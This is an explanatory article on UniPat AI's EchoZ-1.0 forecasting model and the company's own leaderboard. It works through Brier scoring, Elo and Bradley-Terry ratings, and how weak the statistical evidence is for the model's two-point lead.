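# UniPat AI's EchoZ-1.0 and its first place on the General AI Prediction Leaderboard

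## What did UniPat AI announce, and what does an AI forecaster do?

EchoZ-1.0 is an AI model that forecasts events. Given a question such as whether a company will still be the world's most valuable at the end of the month, it answers with a probability. UniPat AI, a company in Beijing, released it in March 2026 as part of Echo, a system that also includes the General AI Prediction Leaderboard, a ranking of AI forecasters. In the March data, EchoZ-1.0 held first place with a rating of 1034.2, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1032.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 1017.2. These are Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. They are calculated from head-to-head results, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins.

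The leaderboard compared 12 models and covered more than 1,000 active questions. UniPat AI's (2026) press release on the cryptocurrency news site The Block named only the top three models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for which it gave no rating. The company counts seven subject areas. *Echo*, an article from the Chinese AI news outlet Machine Heart, lists five: politics, economics, sports, technology and cryptocurrency.

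UniPat runs the leaderboard on which its own model came first. The company acknowledges that this invites suspicion and responds that anyone can look up the questions, forecast probabilities and outcomes on Echo's website.

### The company and its system

UniPat AI says its team has more than ten researchers, who came from the groups behind Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi language models, ByteDance's AI research group Seed, and the phone maker Xiaomi. It says it has venture capital funding but does not name the investors.

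Before its work on forecasting, UniPat AI contributed to *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning presented in January 2026. UniPat is the first affiliation listed on the paper, ahead of Alibaba, Moonshot AI and several universities. It followed in March with a model for scientific research, described in *UniScientist* (UniPat AI, 2026). Language models wrote research problems in more than 50 disciplines, human experts checked them, and each problem came with a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. UniPat trained a model of 30 billion parameters on this material and reported a score of 28.3 on the benchmark FrontierScience-Research, against 25.2 for GPT-5.2. Echo also uses rubrics, to grade reasoning about the future.

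Echo has three parts, according to Machine Heart. An evaluation engine collects questions about future events, has models forecast the answers, and updates the ranking as the answers become known. A training method, which UniPat calls Train-on-Future, grades a model's reasoning on questions that are still open instead of waiting for the outcome. The third part is a prediction API through which other companies' software could send EchoZ-1.0 questions in ordinary language.

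The API, the commercial side of the project, would return a probability for each possible outcome, the evidence ranked by weight, an explanation of how the probabilities would shift if key facts changed, and a list of signals to watch. The intended customers are exchanges, quantitative trading firms and decentralised finance projects, which helps explain why UniPat AI announced a language model on a cryptocurrency site and emphasised beating traders so heavily.

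### What UniPat has released, and when

Echo was producing forecasts by 18 March 2026, the date on the three examples in UniPat's press release. Besthub.dev, which reposted Machine Heart's article, dates it to 30 March. The article's main news was the ranking of AI models, but it already included a comparison with human traders on Polymarket, an exchange where people bet on future events.

The emphasis changed in two releases on 9 and 10 April. The one on The Block led with the claim that EchoZ-1.0 outperforms Polymarket's human traders. In the second, issued from Beijing through GlobeNewswire, UniPat AI (2026) added that five agents running on the model had traded on Polymarket for a week, four of them at a profit. Both releases are company publicity. The Block noted that it does not necessarily endorse the statements, and the GlobeNewswire text circulated as sponsored content. Machine Heart's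 article has more technical detail, but its figures also come from UniPat.

UniPat's next known model was for mathematics. UniPat AI's *UniMath-35B-A3B* describes a system that writes and repairs olympiad proofs and scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Featherless, which hosts the model, gives its publication date as 12 July 2026 and lists it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (*UniMath-35B-A3B*, 2026). UniPat does not seem to have released a successor to EchoZ-1.0 by early December.

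UniMath is also a useful comparison because UniPat published the basic facts about it. The model has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word), and it is based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and those of UniScientist. For EchoZ-1.0, neither the two press releases nor Machine Heart's article gives the size or the base model, or mentions downloadable weights. The release on The Block refers readers to a technical post on UniPat's site. An undated copy of UniPat AI's GitHub page lists four code repositories, none of them for Echo, though the company may have added one since. In April, UniPat was still describing the API as a forthcoming product, with no opening date or price.

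EchoZ-1.0 must have had a base model, since Machine Heart describes Train-on-Future as post-training, which is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. A mid-sized Qwen model would fit UniPat's habits, but that is a guess. The missing detail matters because first place would be more remarkable for a model of 30 billion parameters than for one the size of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without weights or an open API, outsiders can check the forecasts that UniPat has logged but cannot ask the model their own questions.

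### Forecasts as probabilities

A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with a fixed date and a rule for deciding the answer. "Will Nvidia have the largest market capitalisation of any listed company at the close of trading on 31 March?" comes close, but it also needs to name the source that will be used to decide the answer. "Will Nvidia do well this spring?" is too vague. A question's resolution is the moment when its answer becomes known and forecasts can be scored.

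Questions about the future are useful for testing AI because the answers don't exist yet, so a system can't retrieve them. Language models are trained on much of the internet, and many systems can also search it. A model asked to predict last year's election may therefore simply retrieve the result, a problem known as data leakage.

To get a forecast, a developer gives a language model the question, the date, the resolution rule and usually a search tool. The model reads what it finds, writes out its reasoning and gives its forecast as a number. The team behind Prophet Arena, another forecasting benchmark, sees forecasting as a broad test of ability. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* lists several skills involved, including understanding the available information, judging its reliability and combining different perspectives.

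In one published forecast, made on 18 March, EchoZ-1.0 gave Nvidia a 98% chance of remaining the world's most valuable company through the end of the month. The reasons, according to UniPat AI, were Nvidia's lead of about $700 billion with nine trading days to go, option prices that implied a move of only about 2% in the shares, the withdrawal of export controls on AI chips, and uninterrupted production at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. The same day, the model gave a 99% chance that the cryptocurrency ether would not reach a record high by 31 March, since the price would have had to more than double in 13 days. It gave the Oklahoma City Thunder, then leading by three games, an 89.9% chance of finishing first in basketball's Western Conference.

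The model writes the final number as text, like the rest of its answer. Nothing in the way a language model works guarantees that events it calls 90% likely happen nine times in ten. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a hundred events an 80% chance and about eighty of them happen, it is well calibrated at that level. A single outcome can hardly show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because an 80% forecast may have been good even if the event didn't happen.

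Developers can correct poor calibration after the fact. Platt scaling, a common method, fits an S-shaped curve to a model's past forecasts and their outcomes, then uses the curve to push new forecasts towards or away from 50%. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of Metaculus's own analyses and about 80 outside sources, cites one case in which this step improved a system's average error score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. (Metaculus is a long-running forecasting platform, and the score is the Brier score, explained below.)

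### Prices as probabilities

Human forecasts can come from a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A typical contract on Polymarket pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract costs 70 cents, a trader who believes the event has an 80% chance expects to gain 10 cents on average by buying it, while a trader who believes the chance is 60% would rather sell. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until the two sides balance, so people read a price of 70 cents as a probability of about 70%.

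The market price is only an approximate forecast. Traders with more money move the price more, whether or not they know more. Fees and the cost of tying up cash for months can keep the price from matching what traders believe, and in a market with few participants the price may be slow to reflect news. Still, traders have real money at stake, and the price is available at any time until the question resolves, so a researcher can compare it with a model's forecast for the same question at the same time.

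### The Brier score

The usual way to score a single probability is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

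The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event has probability q but is free to state any number p. The event happens with probability q, giving a score of (1 − p)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − q, giving p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term depends only on the belief, so the stated number cannot change it. The first term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so stating the actual belief gives the best expected score. With a belief of 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, stating 1 gives 0.20, and stating 0.5 gives 0.25.

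Without the square, the score would be the distance between forecast and outcome. The same forecaster could then expect 0.32 from stating 0.8 but only 0.20 from stating 1, and would do best to claim certainty. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also proper. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* bases its model leaderboard on this score.

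Proper scores penalize confident errors heavily. EchoZ-1.0's 98% on Nvidia would score 0.0004 if right and 0.9604 if wrong. The logarithmic score is harsher, because its penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecast nears certainty. This may be why some developers don't let their systems forecast 0% or 100%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in an autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum was the practice that most distinguished the better performers among the winning bots.

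Unlike calibration, the Brier score also reflects how well forecasts separate likelier events from less likely ones. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The average Brier score is 0.21. Suppose a second forecaster says 10% on half of the days and 50% on the other half, and it rains at those rates. This forecaster is no better calibrated, but the average score is lower, at 0.17, because the forecasts separate the drier days from the wetter ones.

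An average Brier score depends on the questions as much as on the forecaster. The three forecasts in UniPat's press release were all close to certain. If all three came true, they would average less than 0.004, which even an excellent forecaster could not approach on a set of close elections. They would also do little to separate good models from mediocre ones, since a rival that said 95% on Nvidia would have scored 0.0025, about two thousandths worse. Timing also matters, because a forecast made the day before resolution is usually easier than one made a month earlier. A model could therefore look better than its rivals just by answering easier questions or by answering later. Machine Heart explains that UniPat's leaderboard avoids this by comparing two models only where both forecast the same question at the same time.

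## How does the leaderboard turn forecasts into Elo ratings?

Machine Heart describes Echo's evaluation engine as a four-step loop. The engine collects questions, schedules the models' forecasts, compares forecasts made at the same time, and recalculates the ratings as the answers arrive.

### Where the questions come from

The engine gets its questions by copying contracts from prediction markets such as Polymarket, writing its own about topics trending on services such as Google Trends, and taking submissions from experts in research, engineering and medicine. Neither Machine Heart nor UniPat AI gives the share of each source. UniPat counts seven subject areas and Machine Heart counts five. The expert submissions might help explain the difference, since medicine is not among Machine Heart's five, but that is a guess.

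Market contracts are the easiest to use because they come with a closing date and a resolution rule, but their subjects reflect what people like to bet on. Metaculus, whose staff write questions for its own AI benchmark, says that most of what prediction markets offer is entertainment. A model with a search tool could also look up a contract's price and repeat it, which would often be a decent forecast. Neither account of Echo mentions whether the engine hides prices from the models.

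Writing questions automatically is harder because a trending topic doesn't specify an event, a date or a source that will settle the answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instructs its question-writing model to specify all three, as well as how precise the answer must be.

UniPat has not published an error rate for its generated questions in either account, but a similar system gives some idea of what to expect. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents draft 14,073 questions from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. Other agents checked whether each question was worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. About a tenth of the questions remained after this filtering and the removal of duplicates. The drafting agents needed web access because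 without it they tended to write plausible but outdated questions, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when its operators had already postponed it to 2026.

The same team also automated the resolutions. They used three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro to look up each answer, and a fourth, running on Claude Opus 4.5, when the three disagreed. An expert then checked 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, and two questions should have had no answer because their sources had not published the necessary data. Bosse and colleagues estimated the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

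### When the models forecast

A question can stay open for months, and the best forecast changes with the news, so Echo collects several forecasts per question. Machine Heart reports that a "logarithmic scheduler" sets the forecast times to balance coverage against the amount of computation, but it gives no formula.

One simple schedule of this kind would halve the remaining time at each step. For a question that closes in 64 days, the models would forecast 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days before the deadline. That is seven forecasts per model instead of the 64 a daily schedule would need, and a question open for twice as long would need only one more. For 12 models and 1,000 64-day questions, the total would fall from 768,000 forecasts to 84,000. But four of the seven forecasts fall in the last eight days, so a ranking built on this schedule would lean towards short-range forecasting unless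 its designers gave the early forecasts more weight.

Collecting many forecasts of one event lets researchers follow how a model's predictions change over time. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment for testing and training forecasting agents, does this and scores every forecast against the final outcome. But the comparisons between models on one question all depend on the same outcome, however many forecasts are collected. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so seven forecast times give up to 462 comparisons on a single question.

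This limits how much a large number of comparisons can prove. Bosse and colleagues point out that a forecast is a probability but the outcome is only yes or no, so it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. UniPat's "1,000+ active questions" presumably refers to questions that are still open. Only resolved questions can affect a rating, and neither account gives the number of those.

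If every comparison counts equally, a question with seven forecast times has more influence on the ratings than one with two. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which ranks forecasting systems in a similar way, avoids this by giving each question the same total weight. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) uses a similar approach to rank AI agents that play games, so that a game with many recorded matches cannot dominate the ranking. Machine Heart does not mention any weighting in Echo.

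### Why the engine compares only simultaneous forecasts

Because later forecasts are usually easier, Echo uses point-aligned matches, which compare two models only if both forecast the same question at the same scheduled time. This matters most when a model joins late. Suppose an established model averages a Brier score of 0.20 on forecasts made a month ahead and 0.05 on those made a day ahead, with equal numbers of each, for an overall average of 0.125. A newcomer that has made only day-ahead forecasts, with an average of 0.07, would rank above it in a table of averages. In point-aligned matches, the two are compared only on day-ahead forecasts, and the established model wins with the lower score.

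FutureSearch, where Bosse and his colleagues work, also built a test with the same goal, using events whose outcomes are already known. According to Epoch AI's *BTF-3*, agents forecast 1,907 such questions while searching a frozen copy of the internet, so they cannot look up the answers. All agents search the same copy, and scoring is immediate. Echo takes longer to score forecasts, but it uses events that no model can have seen.

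*EnergyBench* (2026), a live benchmark of electricity-market forecasts, is closer to Echo's method. It compares models only on the same day and the same data series, and leaves a model out of a comparison if its run failed. *EnergyBench* argues that this is defensible only because the organisers run every model themselves, since participants who sent in their own forecasts could skip the difficult days. Echo's engine also has the models forecast on its own schedule, but UniPat runs the engine and owns one of the models in it. A reader could check whether any model skips difficult questions by counting its missing forecasts in the public records and seeing which questions they fall on.

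### How a match is decided

Take three models, A, B and C, which forecast the same event at the same time and give it probabilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40. The event happens. Their Brier scores are

- A: (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04
- B: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09
- C: (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36

A beats B and C, and B beats C. If the event had not happened, the scores would have been 0.64, 0.49 and 0.16, and all three results would have been reversed. On any yes-or-no question, the higher of two different forecasts wins if the event happens, and the lower one wins if it doesn't.

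A mistaken resolution therefore reverses every match on its question. If such mistakes are rare and unrelated to the forecasts, they have little effect. A model that deserves to win 55% of its matches would win 54.5% if 5% of the answers were wrong, so such errors narrow the gaps between models without favouring any of them.

Echo seems to take the size of the gap between scores into account. The simplest system would count A's win over B, by 0.05, the same as its win over C, by 0.32. Both accounts mention a parameter called σ (sigma), but neither gives its definition, its formula, or the value used for the published ratings. UniPat AI calls σ the "core parameter" of its scoring framework and varied it from 0.01 to 0.50 in its tests. That range is about the size of typical gaps between Brier scores, so σ most likely sets how strongly a gap counts as a win.

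A logistic curve can illustrate how this might work, though UniPat's own formula may be different. Let A's share of the win against B be

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/σ))

where d is B's Brier score minus A's. B receives the rest, 1 − s. A gap of zero gives each model half a win, and a gap much larger than σ gives nearly all of the win to the better forecast. For the three models above, the better forecast would receive:

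| Match | Brier gap | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.05 | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.525 |
| B against C | 0.27 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.632 |
| A against C | 0.32 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.655 |

At σ = 0.01 the matches are close to plain wins and losses, and B is penalized almost as much for its near miss as C is for its bad forecast. At σ = 0.50 A barely beats B, and even C receives about a third of a win against A.

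When gaps are small compared with σ, as in the right-hand column, the logistic curve is almost a straight line and the share is close to 0.5 + d/(4σ). Adding up the shares is then nearly the same as adding up the Brier gaps. With a logistic curve, therefore, a small σ amounts to counting wins, and a large σ amounts to averaging Brier scores over shared forecasts. Most of the effect that the choice of σ can have on a ranking comes from the difference between these two methods.

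### From matches to ratings

The Elo formula turns the gap between two ratings into an expected result:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the ratings of A and B, and E is A's expected share of wins against B. E is 0.5 when the ratings are equal, 0.64 when A leads by 100 points, and 0.91 when A leads by 400. The 400 in the formula is a convention that only sets the scale of the ratings.

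In chess, ratings change after each game. A player gains K(S − E) points, where K is a fixed step size, S is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), and E is the expected result. An unexpected win therefore earns more than an expected one. The drawback is that ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose two models start at 1000, K is 32, and each beats the other once. After the first match, the winner has 1016 points and the loser 984. The loser then wins the second match, an upset, and finishes at 1001.5 against 998.5. The two models have identical records but end up three points apart, which is more than the gap between EchoZ-1.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

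Echo avoids this by fitting all the matches at once with the Bradley–Terry model. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) uses the same model alongside ordinary Elo to get more stable rankings. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength p and assumes that A beats B with probability

P_AB = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

If a rating is defined as 400 log₁₀ p plus a constant, this is exactly the Elo formula. The difference lies in how the ratings are found. For any proposed set of ratings, one can calculate how probable they make the results that actually occurred. This quantity is the likelihood:

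L = ∏ P_ij^(s_ij) × (1 − P_ij)^(1 − s_ij)

The product runs over all the matches. In each match, i and j are the two models, and s_ij is model i's result. A win contributes P_ij and a loss contributes 1 − P_ij. For a tie, *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) sets s_ij to 0.5 in the same formula, and s_ij can also be a share, such as the 0.622 in the table. A computer then searches for the ratings that give the highest likelihood.

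At that maximum, each model's total expected wins equal the number of matches it actually won. So if every model meets every other equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking matches a ranking by number of wins. Bradley–Terry is most useful when some pairs have rarely met. Suppose A wins three quarters of its matches against B, and B wins three quarters of its matches against C, but A and C have never met. The fit makes A three times as strong as B and nine times as strong as C, which gives A a predicted 90% chance of beating C.

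That inference assumes that a single number can describe a forecaster. But if a model is excellent on politics and poor on sports, its overall rating will depend on the mix of questions. This is one reason the missing breakdown by source and subject matters.

The Bradley–Terry model fits the illustrative curve exactly for the three forecasts in the example. At σ = 0.50, A finishes 17 points ahead of B and 111 ahead of C. At σ = 0.10, the same forecasts put A 87 points ahead of B and 556 ahead of C, so the gaps are five times as large. Readers therefore need to know both σ and the curve that goes with it to convert a gap on UniPat's leaderboard into a difference in Brier scores.

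The absolute level of a rating is also arbitrary. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave all the expected results unchanged. *EnergyBench* sets the average of its field at 1000, while *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, starts ratings at 1500 and calls this a convention. EchoZ-1.0's rating of 1034.2 suggests that UniPat also centres its scale on 1000, though neither account confirms it. On a scale centred on the field's average, adding a weak model raises every other model's rating. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* deals with this by holding the average rating of a group of unchanged models fixed. Without such a step, a model's rating may rise from one month to the next because weak models joined the leaderboard rather than because its forecasting improved.

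### Compared with averaging Brier scores

The obvious alternative is to rank models by their average Brier scores. This works well if every model answers every question at the same time. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, reports a correlation of 0.993 between Bradley–Terry ratings and average accuracy across 29 models. On a live leaderboard, models join and leave and questions differ in difficulty, so plain averages can mislead, as the example of the late newcomer showed.

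Pairing the forecasts solves most of that problem, even without Elo ratings. One could average the differences between two models' Brier scores across all the forecasts they made on the same questions at the same times. Each question's difficulty would affect both models, and the scores would stay in units with a plain meaning. The Bradley–Terry fit adds a way to combine many such comparisons, including indirect ones, into one list of ratings.

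UniPat justifies its method by its speed. Machine Heart reports experiments in which the ratings converged 2.7 times faster than with "traditional average Brier methods". Presumably this means a model's place in the ranking settled after fewer days or fewer questions. The article does not define convergence, show the data, or say whether the averages came from matched forecasts. If they did not, much of the speedup could come from the matching alone.

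A faster method is valuable on a leaderboard where new models can't be scored until events happen. However, a ranking that settles quickly can still be wrong, since a method that always listed the models alphabetically would converge at once. A more informative test would measure how well the ranking from the first few weeks predicts which models do better on later questions.

UniPat AI says that new models reach a stable rank within 5.4 days. By then, a live leaderboard can have scored a new model only on questions that resolved within 5.4 days of its first forecasts, whatever rating formula it uses. The early rank therefore reflects very short-range forecasting and is little evidence of how the model would do a month ahead.

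Pairwise ratings also discard information, and the amount depends on σ. Suppose one model says 99% and another says 90% for each of ten events, and nine of the ten happen. The second model is perfectly calibrated. The first is overconfident, but it wins nine of the ten matches because 99% beats 90% whenever the event occurs. In the match it loses, its Brier score is 0.98 against 0.81, which makes its average worse, at 0.098 against 0.090.

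With the illustrative curve, the overconfident model would earn 6.56 wins out of ten and finish first at σ = 0.01, but would earn 4.96 and finish second at σ = 0.50. The forecasts and outcomes are the same in both cases, so it matters whether a ranking stays the same when σ changes.

Counting wins also loses the main virtue of the Brier score, which is that forecasters do best by stating what they believe. If a model estimates that an event is 80% likely and its rival forecasts 85%, submitting 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which has a 20% chance by the model's own estimate. Submitting 90% instead would raise its estimated chance of winning to 80%. Models on the leaderboard presumably don't have access to their rivals' forecasts, so they can't adjust their own for each match. But a developer who tuned a model to climb such a ranking could find that more extreme forecasts helped.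 A large σ weakens this incentive because it brings the results closer to differences in Brier scores.

An Elo rating doesn't measure how good the forecasts are. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* notes that only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Twelve poor forecasters could therefore produce the same table as twelve excellent ones. A customer deciding whether to rely on EchoZ-1.0's probabilities would need its average Brier score and its calibration on a known set of questions. UniPat says it publishes the probabilities and outcomes needed to calculate both, but its release and Machine Heart's article give only the ratings and win rates.

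## What does a two-point lead show?

EchoZ-1.0 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.0 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 17.0. On the standard 400-point scale, the Elo formula converts these leads into expected shares of wins:

- against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1 / (1 + 10^(−2.0/400)) = 0.503
- against Claude Opus 4.6, 1 / (1 + 10^(−17.0/400)) = 0.524

In 1,000 matches against each, EchoZ-1.0 would beat Gemini about 503 times and Claude about 524 times.

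UniPat has not confirmed that it uses this scale. *EnergyBench* uses it, but some forecasting rankings use other scales. *Evolving with Open Worlds*, for example, lists 23 systems with Bradley–Terry scores between 40.7 and 62.2. If UniPat's formula used 100 instead of the standard 400, the same leads would correspond to win rates of 51.2% and 59.7%. The calculations below assume the standard scale.

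### Sampling error

A model's share of wins varies from one set of questions to the next, even if its skill stays the same. Two equally good forecasters who play 1,000 independent matches will typically end up 1.6 percentage points away from an even split, which is larger than EchoZ-1.0's expected edge over Gemini of 0.3 percentage points.

To find out how many matches would separate the two models from a tie, one has to decide how often the test may go wrong. A common choice is a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of finding a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. For matches that end in a plain win or loss, the number needed is

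n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (w − 0.5)²

where w is the expected share of wins. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%, and 0.25 is the variance of a single even match. For the lead over Gemini, n is about 237,000. For the lead over Claude, it is about 3,300. The second lead is 8.5 times as large, and because the formula squares the edge, it needs about 72 times fewer matches.

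Echo seems to give only part of a win for a narrow lead. Such graded results vary less than plain wins and losses, so fewer matches are enough. If a typical match ends 0.6 to 0.4 instead of 1 to 0, the results fall only a fifth as far from an even split, and the test needs one twenty-fifth as many matches.

| Typical result of a match | Matches needed for a 2.0-point lead | Matches needed for a 17.0-point lead |
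|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 237,000 | 3,300 |
| 0.75 to 0.25 | 59,000 | 820 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 9,500 | 130 |

Echo's ratings also draw on each model's matches against the other ten. If those matches were independent too, a full round robin among 12 evenly matched models would need only a sixth as many direct matches. The actual reduction is much smaller because the 12 forecasts made at one moment all depend on the same outcome.

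Repeated forecasts of one question raise the numbers. Suppose EchoZ-1.0 gives a bill a higher chance of passing than Gemini does on each of seven forecast dates. It will then win all seven matches or lose all seven, and together they are worth about as much as one. In general, m matches on the same question are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones, where r is the correlation between their results. With seven matches and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.2. A test that needs 237,000 independent matches would then need about 1.4 million matches, from some 196,000 questions.

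Separate questions can also be linked. Bitcoin and ether prices often move together, so one bad week can settle a whole group of cryptocurrency questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that forecasting benchmarks can reward gambling on such links. In its example, a forecaster in 2023 faces questions about American politics in 2025 and thinks either side is equally likely to win the presidential election. If the forecaster assumes one side will win and answers every related question accordingly, they have about an even chance of an excellent score on all of them. Honest forecasts near 50% would do better on average but would rarely come first in a large field.

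Suppose that 1,000 questions had resolved, each with seven forecasts and a correlation of 0.8. The 7,000 matches between EchoZ-1.0 and Gemini would be equivalent to about 1,200 independent ones. If each match were scored as a plain win or loss, the standard error of the lead (the typical size of its random error) would be about 10 rating points. A two-point lead would then be very weak evidence that EchoZ-1.0 is the better forecaster, putting the chance at about 58% for someone with no other information. If matches typically ended 0.6 to 0.4 instead, the standard error would be about 2 points and the chance about 84%.

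The lead over Claude would be 1.7 standard errors in the first case, slightly short of the usual threshold of 1.96, and 8.5 in the second. So the evidence that EchoZ-1.0 forecasts better than Claude Opus 4.6 is considerably stronger than the evidence that it outperforms Gemini 3.1 Pro. The real figures depend on the unpublished σ and number of resolved questions.

### An estimate based on Brier scores

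Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, worked out how many forecasts it takes to show that an AI agent is better than the market. In their benchmark, agents forecast Polymarket contracts, and an agent's edge is the market's Brier score minus its own. With b for the market's probability, p for the agent's and x for the outcome (1 or 0), the edge on one contract is

(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2x(b − p)

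The x² terms cancel, so only the last term is random. If the event's true probability is q, the variance of the edge is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)², so luck affects an agent's score more when its forecast is further from the market's.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov then assume even odds and forecasts that differ from the market by 15 percentage points. With 80% power and a 5% risk of error, the number of resolved forecasts needed is about 0.139 divided by the square of the edge. An edge of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts, an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392, and an edge of 0.005 takes 5,567. These figures are for testing only whether an agent is better than the market, which takes fewer forecasts than testing for a difference in either direction. With the same kind of test, the 237,000 and 3,300 matches above would fall to about 187,000 and 2,600.

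An edge of 0.02 is large. An agent whose probabilities were always exactly right, and always differed from the market's by 15 points, would have an expected edge of 0.15², or 0.0225. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect edges between 0.01 and 0.03 in heavily traded markets.

They illustrate the problem with a simulation of 350 forecasts per agent. Three of the simulated agents based their forecasts on the true probabilities instead of the market price. All three finished slightly ahead of the market, but none of the leads was statistically significant. The largest was 0.0049, with a standard error of 0.0036. The simulation also supports Echo's practice of comparing forecasts made at the same time. The best agent's own Brier score had a standard error of 0.0099, almost three times that of its lead over the market, because subtracting one score from the other largely cancels out question difficulty.

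The variance formula applies to any two forecasts of the same event, including those from two AI models. With the illustrative curve from the previous section and σ = 0.50, a two-point lead corresponds to an average Brier difference of about 0.006. If the two models' forecasts were typically 15 percentage points apart, detecting that difference would take around 4,000 independent questions. At σ = 0.10, it would take tens of thousands.

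The smaller σ seems more likely. At σ = 0.50, the 17-point lead over Claude would imply a Brier difference of about 0.05. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite average scores on ForecastBench, another forecasting test, of 0.096 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records) and 0.121 for the general public, a difference of 0.025. A gap twice that size between two leading AI models would be surprising. This inference depends on a curve that UniPat may not use, but it suggests that the published lead over Gemini is closer to the harder end of the range.

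### UniPat's four stress tests

UniPat AI supports its ranking with four tests. In one, it recalculated the ranking at nine values of σ between 0.01 and 0.50. EchoZ-1.0 came first every time, and Machine Heart adds that no other model kept the same rank throughout. GPT-5.2 moved between second and ninth place.

This rules out the suspicion that UniPat picked a σ that happened to suit its own model. If σ works roughly as in the illustration, EchoZ-1.0 also leads both when the ranking counts wins and when it comes close to averaging Brier scores, which counts in the model's favour.

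But a stable rank across values of σ does not measure sampling error, because all nine rankings use the same forecasts and outcomes. If a few surprising events happened to favour EchoZ-1.0, they probably favoured it at most values of σ. The nine rankings test whether the choice of σ affects EchoZ-1.0's place, but not whether it would lead on a different set of questions.

GPT-5.2's rank varied by seven places across the settings, which shows that some of the lower ranks mean little and that Gemini was not second at every setting. EchoZ-1.0's margin at each of the nine settings would be more useful than its rank, but UniPat's announcement gives only the rank.

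Another test removed between 10% and 70% of the data at random, and UniPat AI reports that the rankings stayed stable. Of the four tests, this one comes closest to measuring sampling error, because random deletions often reverse a lead that is small compared with the noise. With 1,000 independent win-or-lose matches and a two-point lead, dropping 10% of the matches would put the second model ahead in about 29% of random draws, and dropping 70% would do so in about 45%. If EchoZ-1.0 and Gemini never changed places over many draws, the error in their ratings must be much smaller than in this example.

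UniPat does not say how many draws it made, or whether "stable" means that the top two never changed places. It also matters whether the company dropped individual forecasts or whole questions, because dropping whole questions would be a much harder test. If it dropped individual forecasts and each question had seven, about 92% of the questions would keep at least one forecast after a loss of 70%, so most of the surprising outcomes would still be in the data.

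Random removal can also fail to reveal that a ranking depends on a small part of the data. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) looks for the most damaging removal. Its method estimates which comparisons contribute most to one model's lead over another, deletes them, and refits the Bradley–Terry ratings to see whether the order changes. A two-point lead would be easy to reverse this way. In 1,000 direct matches it amounts to 503 wins and 497 losses, so deleting seven well-chosen wins, 0.7% of the matches, would put Gemini ahead.

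UniPat AI also removed between one and six of the 12 models and found the order of the rest "nearly unchanged". This makes it unlikely that the ranking depends on a single opponent, such as a weak model that EchoZ-1.0 beats by an unusual margin. However, UniPat doesn't say how many of the 2,509 possible combinations it tried. "Nearly unchanged" also means that some models may have switched places, and the top two are obvious candidates because only two points separate them.

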